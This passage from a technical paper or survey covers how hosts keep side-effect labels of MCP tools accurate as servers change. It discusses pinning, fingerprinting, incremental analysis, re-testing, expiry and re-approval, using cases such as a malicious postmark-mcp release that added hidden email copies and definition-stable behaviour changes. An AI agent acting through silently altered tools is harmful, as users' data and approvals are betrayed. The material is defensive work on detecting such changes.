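*Pinning* a version means the host keeps running the version somebody examined until a deliberate upgrade. A host pinned to version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` would never have sent the hidden copies. But pinning also keeps old flaws. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes an older release of the MCP project's Git server that treats a certain argument as a command option and creates a file, while a newer release rejects the argument.

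The host also has to pin the libraries the server depends on, because reinstalling the same version of a package can install newer versions of those libraries. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same test calls to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses even though their versions were pinned, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled. The responses don't show whether the tools' effects had changed too.

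Fingerprinting a tool's definition takes little compute and works for remote servers, which make up about half of the registry. It would also improve on common practice. *ETDI* (2025) reports that clients often approve a tool by name and don't check later whether its definition has changed. The paper proposes storing a fingerprint of the approved definition and asking for approval again if the definition changes.

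Such a check raises some needless alarms, because many updates only reword a description. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) also lists new optional parameters as a way tools change. These deserve more attention, because one called `delete_after` could make a write tool destructive even if every existing call worked as before.

More seriously, a tool's effects can change while its definition stays the same. Kim and Kang found this in DBHub, a server for databases. Version 0.22.2 let a particular call change the database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 blocked it. The relevant definitions were identical, so comparing them would not have revealed the change to a host that moved from the newer version to the older one.

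### Re-analysing the changed code

When a package fingerprint changes, the host doesn't have to analyse the whole program again. A side-effect analysis combines each procedure's direct effects with those of the procedures it calls, so an *incremental* analysis can start from the procedures that changed:

1. Update the call graph and recompute the effects of each changed procedure.
2. If a procedure's effects are the same as before, stop there, because its callers can't gain or lose anything through it.
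3. Otherwise, recompute the effects of its callers and continue up the call graph until nothing changes or the analysis reaches the tools.

Labels can stay too severe when an update removes an effect from functions that call each other. In the earlier example, `archive_folder` and `archive_item` call each other, and only `archive_item` moves files directly. Suppose an update replaces the move with a harmless check. If the analysis starts from the old results, each function still appears to move files because the old result for the other includes that effect. The analysis therefore has to reset both functions to their direct effects before it recomputes them.

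The opposite error can occur if the analysis reuses too much of the old call graph. If a program picks a function from a dictionary, adding a dangerous function to that dictionary changes what a procedure can do, even if the procedure itself wasn't edited. A new library version can have the same effect, so the analysis must treat the library's changed code, or its changed entries in the table of library calls, as part of the update.

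Most releases may need little new manual work. Kim and Kang wrote rules for extracting the relevant effects from the source code of four servers and applied them to 32 official releases. The rules worked on 29 releases without release-specific changes, and the other three needed human review. The rules cover only selected effects and arguments.

### Comparing specifications, re-testing and expiry

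For a tool that calls a web API, the host can compare successive versions of the service's OpenAPI document. It should check only the operations the tool uses and any shared schemas they refer to. If a shared schema for ticket updates gains the status "deleted", a PATCH operation may have become destructive even though its own entry hasn't changed. An unchanged document is weak evidence that the tool's effects are unchanged, because the service's developers may have left an effect out of both versions.

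Scheduled re-testing repeats earlier calls and compares the results. It can detect a change in a remote service's behaviour without access to its code, but only if a test call triggers the change and the tester records the effect. In an agent experiment by Chen and colleagues, two replacement tools passed every check because no stored test call triggered the behaviour that differed. Their method also compares only responses, so it would miss a BCC secretly added to an email. *MCPShield* (2026) has a language model compare recent behaviour with an earlier baseline and score the drift from 1 to 5. High scores are reserved in the prompt for behaviour that conflicts with the description or has risky side effects, since ordinary updates change behaviour too.

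An expiry date forces a new examination even when nothing appears to have changed. If a share λ of labels becomes wrong each day and every label expires after *T* days, the share of wrong labels at a typical moment is about

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

because labels are *T*/2 days old on average. With Bharti's rate of about 20 description changes a day among 19,000 servers, a 30-day expiry would leave about 1.6% of description-based labels out of date, and a seven-day expiry about 0.4%. Nobody seems to have measured the rate of hidden changes in services, which matters more because fingerprints can't catch them.

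An expiry date is a poor substitute for a fingerprint where a fingerprint is possible. Bharti runs a commercial scanner that judges registry descriptions, and found that 747 of its 18,543 verdicts applied to text that was no longer published. Only 13 of the 747 had passed their expiry dates. The scanner had judged an old copy of the registry in 379 of these cases, so those verdicts were out of date from the start. A labeller should therefore check that the version it examines is the one the host runs.

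### Two changes to resolve_ticket

Suppose emails to customers are off and the host has correctly labelled `resolve_ticket` as a write. The author then releases a version that saves storage by deleting a ticket's attachments once the ticket is resolved:

```python
requests.delete(f"{HELPDESK}/tickets/{ticket_id}/attachments")
```

The helpdesk deletes attachments permanently, so the tool is now destructive. Its description is still "Mark a support ticket as resolved".

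Now suppose instead that the code stays the same, but the helpdesk's administrator turns emails to customers back on. The tool becomes destructive again, this time without any change to its code, its requests or the helpdesk's replies. The maintenance methods give these results:

| Method | The update deletes attachments | The administrator turns on emails |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Keeps the old code running | No protection |
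| Fingerprint of the definition | No change | No change |
| Fingerprint of the package | Changes | No change |
| Incremental re-analysis | Finds the new request | Finds nothing |
| Comparison of OpenAPI documents | Finds nothing, if the delete operation already existed | Finds nothing |
| Re-test with a stub | Records the new request | Finds nothing |
| Re-test on the live account, with the tester as the customer | May miss it if the test ticket has no attachments | The tester receives the email |
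| Expiry date | Prompts a new examination, possibly late | The same, but useful only if somebody checks the account |

A test ticket with an attachment and the tester's own email address would reveal both changes.

### New labels and old approvals

A registry or security company could re-label each new package version once for everyone, since all users with the same package fingerprint have the same files. It can't do this for settings or accounts, so each company that uses the tool has to check its own. For a service like the helpdesk, the administrator who changes its rules should also be responsible for reporting the change to whoever maintains the host's labels.

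Until someone has examined a new version, the host can keep running the old one or treat the new one as destructive. Similarly, when a description changes, Bharti's scanner marks its verdict as stale but never makes a failing verdict more lenient.

Users may also have clicked "always allow" for the old version. Cancelling that approval after every update would cause many needless prompts. A host could instead keep the approval if

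$$A_{\text{new}} \subseteq A_{\text{approved}}$$

where the sets list everything each version may do, including who receives data, and any unknown effect counts as new. If the update adds an effect, the host should cancel the approval and show the user what has been added. Kraishan similarly recommends asking for consent again when a remote server moves to another host.

A tool can change while a call to it is waiting for approval. With GitHub's MCP server, a call to `create_repository` that gives only a name creates a private repository in version 1.4.0 but a public one in version 1.3.0. If the operator returns to the older version while the user is deciding, the user approves a private repository and gets a public one. In a test with a tool built for the test, Kim and Kang changed a default while 12 calls were waiting for approval, and all 12 had the new effect.

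Their solution stores the exact server version with each call, along with at most one replacement version that an analysis has found acceptable for that call. They tested it on six waiting calls, three of which would have made something public under the replacement version. The system completed the three safe calls and blocked the others. Requiring the original version blocked all six, and accepting the replacement for every call let all six through. A blocked call must restart under the new version, with a new request for approval if the host requires one.
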